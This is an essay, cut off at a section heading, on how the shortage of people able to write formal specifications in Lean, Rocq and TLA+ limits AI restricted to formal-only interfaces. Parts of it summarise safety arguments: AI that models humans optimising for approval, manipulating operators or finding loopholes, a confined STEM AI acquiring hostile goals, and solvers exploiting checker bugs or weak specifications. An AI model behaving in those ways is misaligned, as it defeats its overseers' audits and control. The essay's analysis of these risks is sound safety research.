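# The shortage of people who can write formal specifications as a limit on restricted AI

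## Restricted AI that accepts only formal problem statements

A restricted AI system is one that its developers confine to a technical domain, such as mathematics or engineering, and keep from modelling people or itself. The idea comes from AI safety research, and its supporters hope such a system could solve very hard technical problems while holding almost no information about its users. One way to limit that information is a formal-only interface, which accepts only formal specifications. A formal specification states what someone wants in a language with exact rules, so that a machine can check whether an answer meets it. A solver inside the system searches for a proof, program or design that meets the specification.

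Few people write formal specifications well. If every request has to be formalized by one of them, the supply of good requests may limit the system's useful output more than the solver's power does.

### Why leave people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) give reasons for caution about advanced AI that relies on human models. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about how people think, behave or judge, such as a predictor of whether a person would approve of a plan.

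Their main argument concerns auditing. Suppose engineers ask an advanced system to design a new city's mass transit network. They first test it in a sandbox on invented city data, and the designs look sensible, with metrics and arguments attached. If the system has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design, since the system had no way to aim at appearances. A system that does model human judgement may have optimised for approval where approval and quality differ, and the engineers are auditing it with the same judgement it has learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that the higher the score, the weaker it is as evidence of what the student knows. They concede that leaving out human models does not eliminate the problem, because engineers who reject odd designs and debug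 the system until the oddness disappears are also slowly selecting for designs that fool them. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker, because it acts between versions of the system and not inside each one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. If a programming error (their toy example is a flipped sign in the objective) leaves a system pursuing the wrong objective without limit, they would rather that objective concerned abstract puzzles than anything close to human preferences. Knowledge of human psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate its operators or find loopholes they overlook. Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict people, who pursue goals, might develop parts that pursue their own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think the second effect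 is small.

An undated entry on Arbital, a website of articles on AI alignment, describes a similar design called a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands material objects and technology but models minds only in a short list of approved ways. The restriction also covers the AI's model of itself, partly to make self-improvement harder. In a comment there, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano judged the idea too unlikely to become relevant to be worth thinking about until more urgent problems had run out.

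The proposal closest to a concrete plan is "STEM AI", one of those analysed in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to confirm that it considers nothing outside those problems. Without a rich picture of human behaviour, the model should be much less able to trick people.

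### What the restriction costs

Hubinger thinks the best possible STEM AI would likely, in the limit, acquire goals that set it against humans, so its safety depends entirely on confinement. Confining the model's thinking to technical matters is not quite enough, because it could still create other models that consider more. Developers would need some further condition, such as preventing the trained model from running any optimisation process of its own.

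The other difficulty is that confining an advanced AI to technical problems could massively limit its usefulness, though Hubinger notes that protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring enormous economic gains and help cure major illnesses. STEM AI also cannot help align later AI systems with human wishes, because its own safety comes from not modeling humans at all. Hubinger fears that the technology it produces could make powerful AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned.

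Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several drawbacks to building AI without human models. Modelling humans may be the best route to high performance on many tasks. Explicit task statements are fragile because people tend to leave out things they care about. It is also hard to see how to put a system without human models to good use, since a useful task must first be turned into a well-specified one that does not depend on knowledge of people. In their view, only a human or another system without human models can do this. Taken strictly, their argument rules out placing an ordinary chatbot in front of the solver, because they consider AI trained on human-written text significantly more likely to develop human models than AI trained in an artificially generated world, though they base this on judgement rather than experiment.

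### Why the interface would be formal

A paragraph asking for a transit design in ordinary language reveals the writer's language, priorities and assumptions, and a system needs some understanding of people to fill in what the writer left unsaid. A theorem about networks of points and lines leaves no such gaps. The designers of an interface could also strip out comments and replace every meaningful name with an arbitrary one without changing the theorem's meaning. A formal-only interface would still pass on some information about people, though less than ordinary language does. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who set them, especially when the puzzles encode some human concern.

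The second advantage is that users need not trust the solver, because proofs are often hard to find but easy to check. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) concludes that present-day AI models can keep generating candidate proofs even though they make mistakes, since a separate, non-AI checker rejects the bad ones. *Provably safe systems* (2023) applies the same reasoning to far stronger machines, since no degree of intelligence enables a system to prove a mathematical falsehood. A clever system might still exploit a bug in the checker, but a checker, unlike a large trained model, is a small program that people can study and rewrite independently.

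Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this idea to its extreme. In an invented dialogue, Alice keeps proposing safer question-answering machines and Bob keeps finding holes in them. They arrive at a machine that outputs only proofs of theorems chosen in advance and stated in standard set theory. The proofs go to a verifier, which outputs a single bit and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work but objects that the machine is now useless, because most of the work in his field is thinking up the theorems. Alice replies, with some justification, that it could still advance mathematics by two centuries. The formal-only interface discussed here is less restrictive, since users receive the proof, program or design itself, but Bob's objection still applies because somebody has to know what to ask for and how to state it.

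### Specification, proof and checking

A formal proof is a sequence of steps from accepted assumptions to a stated conclusion, each justified by a fixed rule of logic. People usually write such proofs in a proof assistant. The Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library* defines a proof assistant as software that provides a language for defining objects, specifying their properties and proving that the specifications hold. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The rest of the software helps build proofs, and errors there do little harm as long as the kernel is sound.

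**Lean** is an open-source proof assistant and programming language. People use it to state mathematical theorems and properties of software; Amazon's engineers, for instance, use it to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Nobody has to begin from nothing, because a community library called Mathlib supplies nearly two million lines of formalised mathematics, according to Lean's account of the library. AI developers now publish in Lean too. The Lean home page lists a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic among recent results, and also displays this short statement:

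```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

Read aloud, the formula is "For every natural number n, there exists a p such that n is at most p and p is prime." This means there is a prime at or above every natural number, so the primes never run out. The word "infinite" appears only in the theorem's name, which has no logical force. A reader has to recognise that the formula is equivalent to saying there are infinitely many primes.

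Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began **Rocq**, formerly Coq, at a French research institute in 1984, according to the Rocq website. It too has a small checking kernel, and people use it to state both theorems and software specifications. It can also extract a working program, in a language such as OCaml or Haskell, from a development whose properties users have proved. CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, was built this way. Its central theorem states, roughly, that the compiled program behaves as the original does, and the Rocq developers report that it runs about as fast as the widely used compiler GCC in many cases.

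**TLA+** describes systems that change over time. Its creator, Lamport, in *My TLA+ Home Page*, calls it a high-level language for modelling programs and systems, especially those in which many processes run at once or on separate machines. A TLA+ model gives the possible starting states of a system and the steps it may take from one state to the next. Engineers then state properties that should hold in every possible run, and most of them use a model checker, a program that explores the reachable states and reports any violation. Lamport, in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, illustrates the approach with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers M and N: set x to M and y to N, keep subtracting the smaller from the larger, and stop when they are equal. A property for this method could be:

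```
Correct == (x = y) => (x = GCD(M, N))
```

The formula means that whenever x equals y, x is the greatest common divisor of M and N. The double equals sign means "is defined as", and the arrow means "implies". An engineer would ask the checker to confirm the property in every reachable state. Requiring the method to finish takes a separate property, `<>(x = y)`, read as "eventually x equals y". Some requirements cannot be stated directly in TLA+. Lamport notes that it can assert that every run of some described kind ends correctly, but not that 99% of all possible runs do.

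### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer wants a routine that looks up a number in a sorted list. If the AI accepts only formal problem statements, she or a colleague with the right training must first translate that request into a formal specification.

The Lean reference manual documents a procedure for checking a solver's work, and lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for it. In a trusted environment, an engineer who wants a routine writes a file called a challenge. It contains the theorem statements, with the placeholder `sorry` wherever the solver must supply a proof or a missing definition, including the routine itself. The solver returns a second file with the gaps filled in. A tool called comparator builds that file inside a sandbox, so that hostile code cannot reach the user's machine. It then confirms that the statements and all the definitions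 behind them match the challenge exactly, that the proofs use only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts them. In its strictest mode, it runs several independently written kernels. The engineer gets the routine only after these checks pass, and she doesn't need to know how the solver found it.

Writing the challenge file takes judgment and is easy to get wrong, while every later step is mechanical. The Lean home page displays a theorem about such a lookup routine: if the list is sorted and the routine answers "none", then the number is absent from the range searched. The theorem is adequate there, beside an existing program, but it would be a poor specification to give an untrusted solver on its own. A routine that always answers "found at position 0" never answers "none", so it satisfies the theorem without looking at the list. The engineer needs a second theorem, requiring that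 any reported position actually hold the number. If she cares about speed, she needs a third, since a routine that checks every entry in turn would satisfy the first two.

Lean can establish that a proof is valid but, according to its manual, "not whether it is the intended statement", so its kernel would not catch an omission from a specification. Checking for that takes a trained person, who must learn more than the symbols. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) identifies the difficulty as abstracting what users require and translating it into a formal language. For TLA+, *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026) identifies the key skill as deciding what to leave out of a model, which differs from programmers' habits of hiding details and organizing code in layers. A specification-literate person can write a specification that captures the intended meaning and can notice when one does not. AI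 models now write formal specifications too, but *Specula* (2026) found that the TLA+ models they produce often misrepresent the software.

The engineer's request was small, and she could find the missing theorem with a little thought. A request for a new compiler, an aircraft controller or a drug-design method would need far more definitions, and the same kind of mistake could occur in each one. If only a few people can write such requests correctly, that shortage may limit how much a restricted system can deliver.

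## What it takes to state one problem formally

A correct formal request draws on four abilities, which people often treat as one and call "knowing formal methods". The request's author has to know the subject, such as group theory or the way a database copies records between machines. She has to choose what to require and what to leave out. She has to write her choice in Lean, Rocq or TLA+ so that the formula means what she thinks it means. Someone or something then has to prove the result. With a formal-only interface, the solver does the proving and the people outside do the rest.

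### Where the skills come apart

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI-written TLA+, divides the work in much the same way. To model a small piece of an operating system, an author must understand what each function does, decide how to represent it, and then state the properties it should have. Once the model exists, a model checker searches its states, so the list does not include proof.

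Deciding what to include in a specification is hard even for someone who knows the notation. Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, examined 16 reports from industry and found that the main obstacles for engineers were learning formal methods and choosing the right level of abstraction. A model with too much detail can have more states than a checker can search, while one with too little detail adds little to what the engineers already knew.

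A specification can safely omit some details, but it is hard to know which omissions the client would regret. The essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* imagines a client who asks for a unit converter on a web page without saying whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the client would be happy with any of them, the request was complete.

The same division appears in mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open research problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 misformalisations, which are formal statements that Lean accepts but that differ from what their authors intended. In 252 of these, the ordinary-language problem was clear but the translation was wrong. In 23, the source relied on an unstated convention. For instance, one question about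 sets of whole numbers up to N was meant only for large N. In the other 16, the source text itself was wrong.

A Lean expert who doesn't know the field can fix a translation error fairly easily but will struggle with an error in the source, so the project requires its reviewers to know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. The tally probably overstates the share of errors that come from the language alone, since mistakes about the subject are the hardest to notice.

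Proving can be separated fairly cleanly from the rest of the work. The collection contains 1,642 open conjectures, each with a precise statement and no proof. When OpenAI proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, its Lean version reused the collection's statement, changing only things like imports and notation. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) makes the same separation for TLA+. It supplies finished specifications (the ones it lists are 46 to 390 lines long) and asks only for the proofs.

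*Formal Conjectures* says, however, that it is notoriously difficult to state a problem correctly without also proving it, because a failed proof often exposes a bad definition. To compensate, the collection includes small test theorems. For example, someone who defines a new kind of number also proves that a few familiar numbers qualify and a few others don't. Such tests and other basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection. A solver could supply the proofs, but a person still has to think of tests that would catch a mistake.

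A count of proof experts is therefore partly a count of the wrong people. It includes people who can prove almost anything in Lean but know nothing about aircraft control, and leaves out engineers who write good TLA+ models but have never proved a theorem about them.

### A subtraction that stops at zero

Here is a Lean statement that looks like school arithmetic:

```
theorem sub_then_add (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a
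```

It seems to mean that taking b away from a and then adding it back returns a. But ℕ means that a and b are natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction has to return a natural number for every pair, so Lean returns 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative. If a is 2 and b is 5, then 2 − 5 gives 0 and adding 5 gives 5, not 2, so the theorem is false.

Lean reports no error, because a false statement can still be well-formed. The author can repair it by adding the assumption `b ≤ a` or by declaring a and b to be integers (ℤ). The right repair depends on whether the quantities she was describing can fall below zero, as a temperature can but stock in a warehouse can't.

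This mistake can be detected, since no solver can prove the theorem and a good one will find the counterexample. A mistake that produces a true statement can do more damage. Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that no withdrawal exceeds the balance, and its engineer writes `0 ≤ balance - amount` with both quantities as natural numbers. That holds for every balance and amount, because subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero. The solver would return a valid proof at once, and the bank would have no protection against overdrafts. The engineer should have written `amount ≤ balance`.

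*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) calls accidental subtraction of natural numbers a common mistake and describes a prototype tool that flags it unless a suitable assumption is in force. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have made similar mistakes. One defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of every power of the variable to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition until someone restricted it to powers up to the degree. The contributor may well have understood polynomials perfectly; the error came from a detail of how Lean represents them.

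### A lock that nobody can take

The other failure occurs even when the author knows the language well. Programs that run side by side often share something that only one of them may use at a time, such as a file. The stretch of code that uses it is called the critical section, and a lock guards the entrance. Cheng and colleagues print a TLA+ model of a spinlock, a simple kind of lock that a waiting process keeps trying in a loop. Each process, or "thread", is idle, trying, spinning or holding the lock. The model includes this property:

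```
MutualExclusion ==
  Cardinality({t \in Threads : pc[t] = "locked"}) <= 1
```

The expression in braces is the set of threads that hold the lock, and `Cardinality` counts them. The property is that in every state at most one thread is in the critical section.

If we change the design so that a thread trying to take the lock spins forever, even when the lock is free, no thread ever enters the critical section. The count is then 0 in every state, which is within the limit of 1, so the model checker reports no violation. A solver asked for any design that satisfies `MutualExclusion` could return this useless one and fully meet the request.

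The author needs a second property, which could read:

```
SomeoneEnters ==
  (\E t \in Threads : pc[t] \in {"trying_blocking", "spinning"})
    ~> (\E t \in Threads : pc[t] = "locked")
```

The symbol `\E` means "there exists" and `~>` means "leads to", so the formula requires that whenever some thread is waiting, some thread holds the lock then or later. The broken design does not meet this requirement.

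A correct spinlock may fail it too. TLA+ allows runs in which the system stops, so the author must add a fairness condition, which requires that a thread able to take a step eventually takes it. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) lists a missing fairness condition as one way a syntactically correct specification can describe the wrong behaviour.

An engineer still has to decide whether `SomeoneEnters` is strong enough, since it allows one thread to wait forever while the others take turns. A stricter property would require that every waiting thread eventually gets its turn, but an ordinary spinlock does not satisfy it, so the solver would have to find a different and perhaps slower design. Deciding whether the stricter property justifies the change in design requires knowing how the lock will be used, as well as being fluent in TLA+.

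### When nobody has decided what to require

An expert could list the lock's few properties in an afternoon. Mike Dodds, who works at the formal methods company Galois, doubts that most systems have any such list. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he imagines aliens who will spare humanity if it delivers a fully verified version of the compiler GCC within a year. The task would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, humanity would be lost, because nobody can say precisely what a web browser is. Dodds thinks that outside a few domains there is no precise and coherent specification to write, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has written one yet.

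He describes the exceptions as systems with a clean mathematical description, a clear boundary, broad agreement about what they should do, and a specification that stays fairly stable as the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and the small cores of operating systems meet these conditions, and they are also where formal verification has succeeded.

His main evidence is the PDF file format, which has a well-maintained standard and many working readers. Galois spent several years trying to formalise it. This was difficult because users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each a little differently. Most files in a large collection of real PDFs were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. The finished specification matched neither what readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do.

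Dodds meets the same trouble with clients. Some produce two slides when asked for a specification, and others produce 7,000 pages of requirements. When asked whether a system should allow a particular behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it. Training more people to write Lean wouldn't help much here, because the client has to make the missing decision. *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues' record of a 2025 seminar, summarises a related talk by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, who questioned the assumption that written requirements already contain the information needed to formalise them. In his preliminary study, people designing search-and-rescue drones drew on unstated knowledge of the context and reworked the problem several times before they settled on what it meant.

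Still, PDF is an unusually hard test, because any specification has to account for decades of inconsistent files and programs. Someone who asks a restricted system for a new file format doesn't have this problem and can reject every malformed file. A request can also cover only part of what a program does. Dodds himself gives the example of the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that ordinary programs are free of memory errors but guarantees nothing else about their behavior. His argument applies most strongly to replacing large existing systems, and much less to mathematics or new components with narrow jobs.

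The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) is more hopeful. He argues in *Prediction* that AI will make proofs much easier to produce and so bring formal verification into ordinary software development. Specifications will still take expertise and careful thought, but he calls writing one "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. His example of a handwritten proof is for seL4, a verified operating system core. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line, and 200,000 lines of proof. He guesses that a few hundred people can write such proofs, but this counts people who do the part of the work that a restricted AI would do itself.

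A smaller project supports the comparison. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) covers a protocol that lets a group of MongoDB database servers change its membership safely. Only 359 of the 3,189 lines of TLA+ specify the protocol. The proof took about four person-months, plus one or two more to find an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A solver would do almost all of that work.

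Kleppmann and Dodds disagree less than their titles suggest. Dodds also believes that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive", and both expect specification to become the harder part as proofs become easier to produce. But Kleppmann only compares specification with proof, and specifying seL4 could be twenty times easier than proving it correct and still take a year. Working out how many requests a restricted system would receive requires knowing how many hours a specification takes.

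### How long one statement takes

The best measurements come from people who built collections of Lean problems by hand. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) formalises 640 problems from a North American university mathematics competition in both Lean and Isabelle, another proof assistant, and 412 of them in Rocq as well. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates, all with some experience of proof assistants, wrote the 1,692 statements. Each statement took about 25 minutes to write and about 10 more for a second person to check. At that rate, the whole collection took roughly 990 hours, which includes searching libraries for the right definitions but not writing any proofs.

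The twenty-five-minute figure also excludes most of the work of choosing what to state, because the competition's organisers had already picked the problems and worded them carefully. It is close to the time needed just to translate a problem into the formal language.

Small programs take about as long to specify. In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote Lean specifications for 161 short programming exercises, averaging 25 minutes each plus 15 minutes of review. Some took more than an hour. The annotators had more to decide here, because they wanted each specification to describe the result without giving away a method. They could not specify three other exercises. One of these asked for an MD5 checksum, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, which is almost impossible to specify without writing out the whole calculation.

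Faster work is possible but not obviously better. *MiniF2F* (2021) reports about 15 minutes per statement for school and olympiad problems, plus half as long again for review. But in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found mismatches between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the *MiniF2F* problems.

Research mathematics takes more work to state formally when Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts. *Formal Conjectures* includes 251 files of supporting definitions and results that Mathlib did not contain. For *LeanCat* (2025), a set of problems in category theory, a very abstract branch of algebra, several AI models drafted the statements. The organisers then held a three-day workshop where Lean experts wrote the statements that no model had got right, along with some of the proofs. Later authors can reuse a definition once someone has written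 it, so the average effort per problem early in a project will overstate the eventual average.

Work on TLA+ models of real systems takes days rather than minutes. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that three successive revisions of an existing model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, took 18, 8 and 40 hours. One person, already fluent in TLA+ and familiar with the code, did the work. These hours exclude the work of writing the original model, which supplied most of the variables and all the protocol's safety properties.

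By contrast, *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper*, on Lamport's website, reports that an Amazon engineer took a couple of weeks in total to learn TLA+ from scratch and write a detailed specification of parts of the DynamoDB database. He already knew the subject, because he had designed those parts himself and written informal proofs about them.

Some larger figures combine several kinds of work. *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025) reports that designing, understanding, specifying and proving one protocol took about two person-months, spread over three people, so the specification alone must have taken less. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) describes a process that "spanned months" even though AI models produced much of the TLA+, but those months also covered proofs, test programs, an audit of older code and writing the article.

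Cheng and colleagues say that modelling a complex real system takes months to years. This is a general remark, without measurements, and it refers to models that must match running code. The essay *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* explains why matching the code takes so much work. A design specification can ignore details that a program has to settle, but not if it must match the program. Many requests to a restricted system would be for something new, with no code to match, so specifying them should take less time than Cheng and colleagues suggest.

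At the high end, *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that a set of eight to ten "big" specifications for the world's core software would take 100 to 120 person-years, or 10 to 15 person-years each. Its examples include processor instruction sets, databases and compilers, several of which Dodds would also count as naturally specifiable. These specifications would be shared foundations that many later requests could build on, so the effort of writing them is a poor guide to the effort a typical request would take.

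Three working values follow from these figures, counting 1,800 working hours in a year:

| Value | Time for one statement | Kind of problem | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 minutes | A well-worded mathematics problem or small program, with its definitions already in a library | Tsoukalas and colleagues; Thakur and colleagues; includes review |
| Middle | 80 hours | A new design model of a real protocol, by someone who knows the protocol | The Amazon and ZooKeeper figures |
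| High | 1,800 hours | A detailed model of a large existing system | Cheng and colleagues' "months to years" |

The low value is a measured average. The middle value is a judgement, because the Amazon figure includes training and the 66 ZooKeeper hours leave out the original model. The high value is accurate only to about an order of magnitude. One full-time specialist could write about 2,700 statements a year at the low value, 22 at the middle value and one at the high value. All three values assume that people write the statements without much help from AI, and that somebody already knows what to ask for.

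## How many people can write formal specifications

If a formal specification takes 80 hours to write, one full-time specialist could write about 22 a year. Estimating worldwide output also requires the number of specialists, which nobody has counted. They share no licence or job title, and most are mathematicians, database engineers, doctoral students or security researchers who write Lean, Rocq or TLA+ for part of their work. There are partial counts based on a library's authors, a forum's members, survey respondents and the staff of a few companies, but none measures how many people can write a specification.

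Together, these counts suggest that between 1,000 and 4,000 people could specify a new system today, and that three or four times as many could state a simple problem. Both ranges are wide because many of these people have never published any formal text, so estimating their number is mostly guesswork.

### The authors of Lean's library

Mathlib, the community library of formal mathematics, keeps a public log of every change and its author. In January 2024, Levinson (2024) asked on the Lean chat forum, in *Number of contributors to mathlib?*, how many people had contributed. Moritz Firsching answered by counting the names in the logs. He found 330 for the older library, written in Lean 3, and 210 for its successor in Lean 4, which came to 425 after he merged the two lists. The true total was slightly lower because a few people appear twice under different spellings.

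The library had 770 contributors by August 2026, according to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), slides for a workshop in Berlin. The Lean community's undated *Mathlib statistics* page gives 588. Its totals for definitions and theorems are also lower, so it probably dates from between the earlier count and Rothgang's. If the 770 include authors from the Lean 3 years, the total grew by about 80% in 31 months and doubles roughly every three years. If they cover only the current library, growth should be measured from 210 and has been much faster.

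The figure of 770 overstates the number of people who can write specifications in Lean. It counts anyone whose change reached the library, even if that change only corrected a comment or shortened somebody else's proof. It also includes people who have since stopped contributing. Firsching's lists of contributors to the old and new libraries give a rough idea of how many stop. The two lists add up to 540 names and the merged list has 425, so 115 names were on both. Half a year after the community finished moving the contents across, only about a third of the old library's contributors had contributed to the new one. Variant spellings make that overlap look smaller than it was, and some people may have come back later. Still, a good share of the 770 have probably moved on to other things, and they could still state a theorem, though perhaps not quickly.

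In the same discussion, Oliver Nash suggested a way to measure how few people do most of the work. He proposed taking six months of changes, ranking contributors by the lines they added, and counting how many it takes to reach 95% of the total, but nobody posted a result. Nash admitted that this would be unfair to people who shorten proofs, and another member pointed out that cleaning up or renaming can touch many lines without being very hard.

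The project's roles are the nearest substitute. Rothgang lists 60 reviewers, 28 of whom are maintainers with the authority to accept a contribution. So about 8% of contributors review other people's work, and fewer than 4% can approve it. Reviewers have to judge whether a definition captures the right idea and whether a theorem says what its author meant, so they are the most visible group of people who can do a statement audit. There must be more than 60 such people, because some capable mathematicians choose not to review.

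A count of Mathlib contributors also leaves out people who use Lean elsewhere, such as the engineers who verify Amazon's Cedar language. Many mathematical projects also keep their files outside Mathlib. One of them formalised Carleson's theorem, a hard result about when a sum of waves converges to the function it is meant to represent. Its 28 contributors wrote 35,000 to 40,000 lines of Lean, and Rothgang notes that many of them were undergraduates or did not specialise in that branch of mathematics. They worked from a "blueprint", a detailed written proof that divided the argument into small steps. A volunteer could pick a step and write it in Lean without deciding what the project should state next.

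The Carleson project is good evidence that many people with some Lean experience can write a correct statement from a clear text. It is much weaker evidence that those 28 people could have written a specification from scratch, because the blueprint had already settled most of the choices that make specification hard.

A contribution is also weaker evidence of its author's own skill than it was a few years ago. Rothgang warns his audience against "vibe-writing" Lean, which means having an AI model write code that you don't understand yourself. Presumably he warns them because people do this.

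### Forum members and installations

Lean FRO's *About*, a page by the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, gives much larger figures. The community's chat forum passed 5,000 members in November 2021 and 10,000 in September 2024. The Lean extension for a popular code editor had more than 30,000 installations in 2024 and had passed 100,000 in total by September 2025.

For each of the 770 Mathlib authors, there were already 13 forum members two years earlier and 130 installations one year earlier. Both totals include many people who cannot write Lean. Somebody may join the forum only to ask one question or follow discussions. Each computer counts as a separate installation, so a person with a laptop and a desktop counts twice, and a student who opened Lean for one class counts as much as a maintainer. More than 50 university courses have used Lean, and their students must account for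 many of the installations.

The number of people who can state a simple problem in Lean lies somewhere between the number of Mathlib contributors and the number of forum members. I don't think it is near the bottom of that range, because contributors must follow the library's conventions, find something it lacks and answer reviewers' objections, none of which is needed to write down a competition problem correctly. The seven students who wrote the PutnamBench statements, for instance, needed only some experience with proof assistants.

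The forum's membership doubled in 34 months, close to the three-year doubling time estimated from Mathlib's author count. The similar results from two such different measures give some reason to trust this growth rate, but neither shows whether the number of highly skilled people is growing as quickly as the number of beginners.

### Who answered the Rocq survey

The best information on Rocq users comes from a survey in February 2022, when the program was still called Coq. In *Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users*, de Almeida Borges, Casanueva Artís and colleagues (2023) report 466 responses, which they believed to be the most that any survey of proof assistant users had received. Of the respondents, 390 had used Coq in the previous year.

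About 64% of the Coq users had more than two years of practice, and about 40% had more than five. Applying those shares to the 390 recent users gives roughly 250 and 155 people. About 17% had used Coq to learn something but never for teaching, research or industrial work. About two thirds used it to verify software, so as a group they are closer than Mathlib's contributors to the engineers who might send requests to a restricted system.

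In a summary on the Coq discussion forum, the survey organisers said that respondents were mostly aged 20 to 39 and mainly computer scientists, and that many had doctorates. The organisers had expected mostly academics and students, but a significant share worked in the private sector. This matters for the estimate because people in companies tend to leave no public trace of their work.

The survey certainly missed many users. The organisers advertised it mainly on Coq's own forums and mailing list, and it had 109 questions, of which the closed ones alone took about half an hour. Someone who used Coq twice a year was unlikely to hear of it and had little reason to finish it. Language also affected who responded. Volunteers translated the questions into Chinese, and 44 people used that version, 30 of them in mainland China. The organisers couldn't find Japanese or Russian translators, although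 Coq has a large enough audience in Japan to support teaching materials in Japanese.

Nobody knows what proportion of users replied. There were about 1,000 active users in 2022 if two in five replied, and 3,900 if one in ten did. Experienced users probably replied more readily than casual ones, since they read the forums and care about the program's future, so the count of 250 respondents with more than two years of practice needs a smaller correction. Multiplying it by two to five gives 500 to 1,250 people. That range of multipliers is my guess, and nothing in the survey narrows it.

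Years of practice are also an imperfect measure of skill at writing specifications. A researcher can spend five years using Rocq to prove theorems about one small programming language that she defined in her first month.

### TLA+ and the school bus

Public counts work worst for TLA+. Its typical user is an engineer who models a design before building it, and the model stays inside the company. Lamport says in *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* that companies usually don't discuss their engineering methods and that almost all their specifications are proprietary. He knew Intel and Amazon used TLA+ because he happened to have contacts there who were willing to talk. He didn't learn that another group had used it to build an operating system until they published a book. If the language's inventor has to rely on contacts and publications to find out who uses it, nobody else is likely to have a complete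 list.

The visible community of people who write formal specifications is very small. The blog emptysqua.re (2025), by the MongoDB engineer A. Jesse Jiryu Davis, describes the 2025 TLA+ community event, the first of its kind in North America. About 20 people came, half from universities and half from industry, and there were eight talks. Davis already knew most of the attendees. He recalls that a 2021 conference drew more people, perhaps because it shared a venue with a large software conference. Attendance evidently depends on where the meeting is and what else is on, so it is a poor measure of how many people can write TLA+.

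The most quoted estimate comes from Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+ to companies. The software blogger Congdon quotes him as saying that every TLA+ expert in the world would probably fit in a large school bus. A large American school bus seats 70 or 80 people. This is a rough guess, but Wayne is better placed than most to make it, since he says most of his income comes from training and coaching TLA+ users.

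Wayne's busload counts only experts, so it leaves out people who are productive at writing specifications but don't call themselves experts. A 2022 survey of the TLA+ community offered respondents five descriptions of their own ability, which appear in the public analysis code in tlaplus' *TLA+ Surveys* (2022). They ranged from "I can neither read nor write TLA+" to "I am an expert", with "I am productive writing TLA+" just below expert. A restricted system would need only a productive writer for most requests.

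Of the two remaining descriptions, one was for people who can write simple specifications, and the other was for people who can write specifications that are useful at work but struggle to do so. The analysis code ranks the second group lower. For a restricted system, I would rank them higher, because an engineer who labours for a month over a useful model of a real database has produced something that a solver can work on. An engineer who easily writes specifications for textbook exercises may never have had to choose what to leave out.

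The survey could not have measured the size of the community, because the invitation went to the TLA+ mailing list (Andrew, 2022, *TLA+ Community Survey*). An engineer who learned the language from a colleague and never joined the list would not have seen it.

Other remarks about scarcity in TLA+ concern the tools rather than the language. In Computer Things' *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025), Wayne says that only a handful of people know how to write "overrides", pieces of Java that extend what the model checker can do. At the 2025 event, Andrew Helwer warned that nobody understands large parts of the main tools' code. Both are weaknesses in a technology companies rely on, but an engineer can specify a protocol without knowing how to write an override.

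I would guess that between 200 and 1,500 people are productive in TLA+. I get the low figure by assuming a few dozen in each of a handful of large technology companies, plus the academics, and the high figure by assuming a few hundred at each of the largest cloud companies, where such protocols are everyday work. A company could have many such people without employing anyone Wayne would include in his count, since the Amazon engineer learned TLA+ and specified parts of DynamoDB within a couple of weeks.

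### Companies that employ specialists

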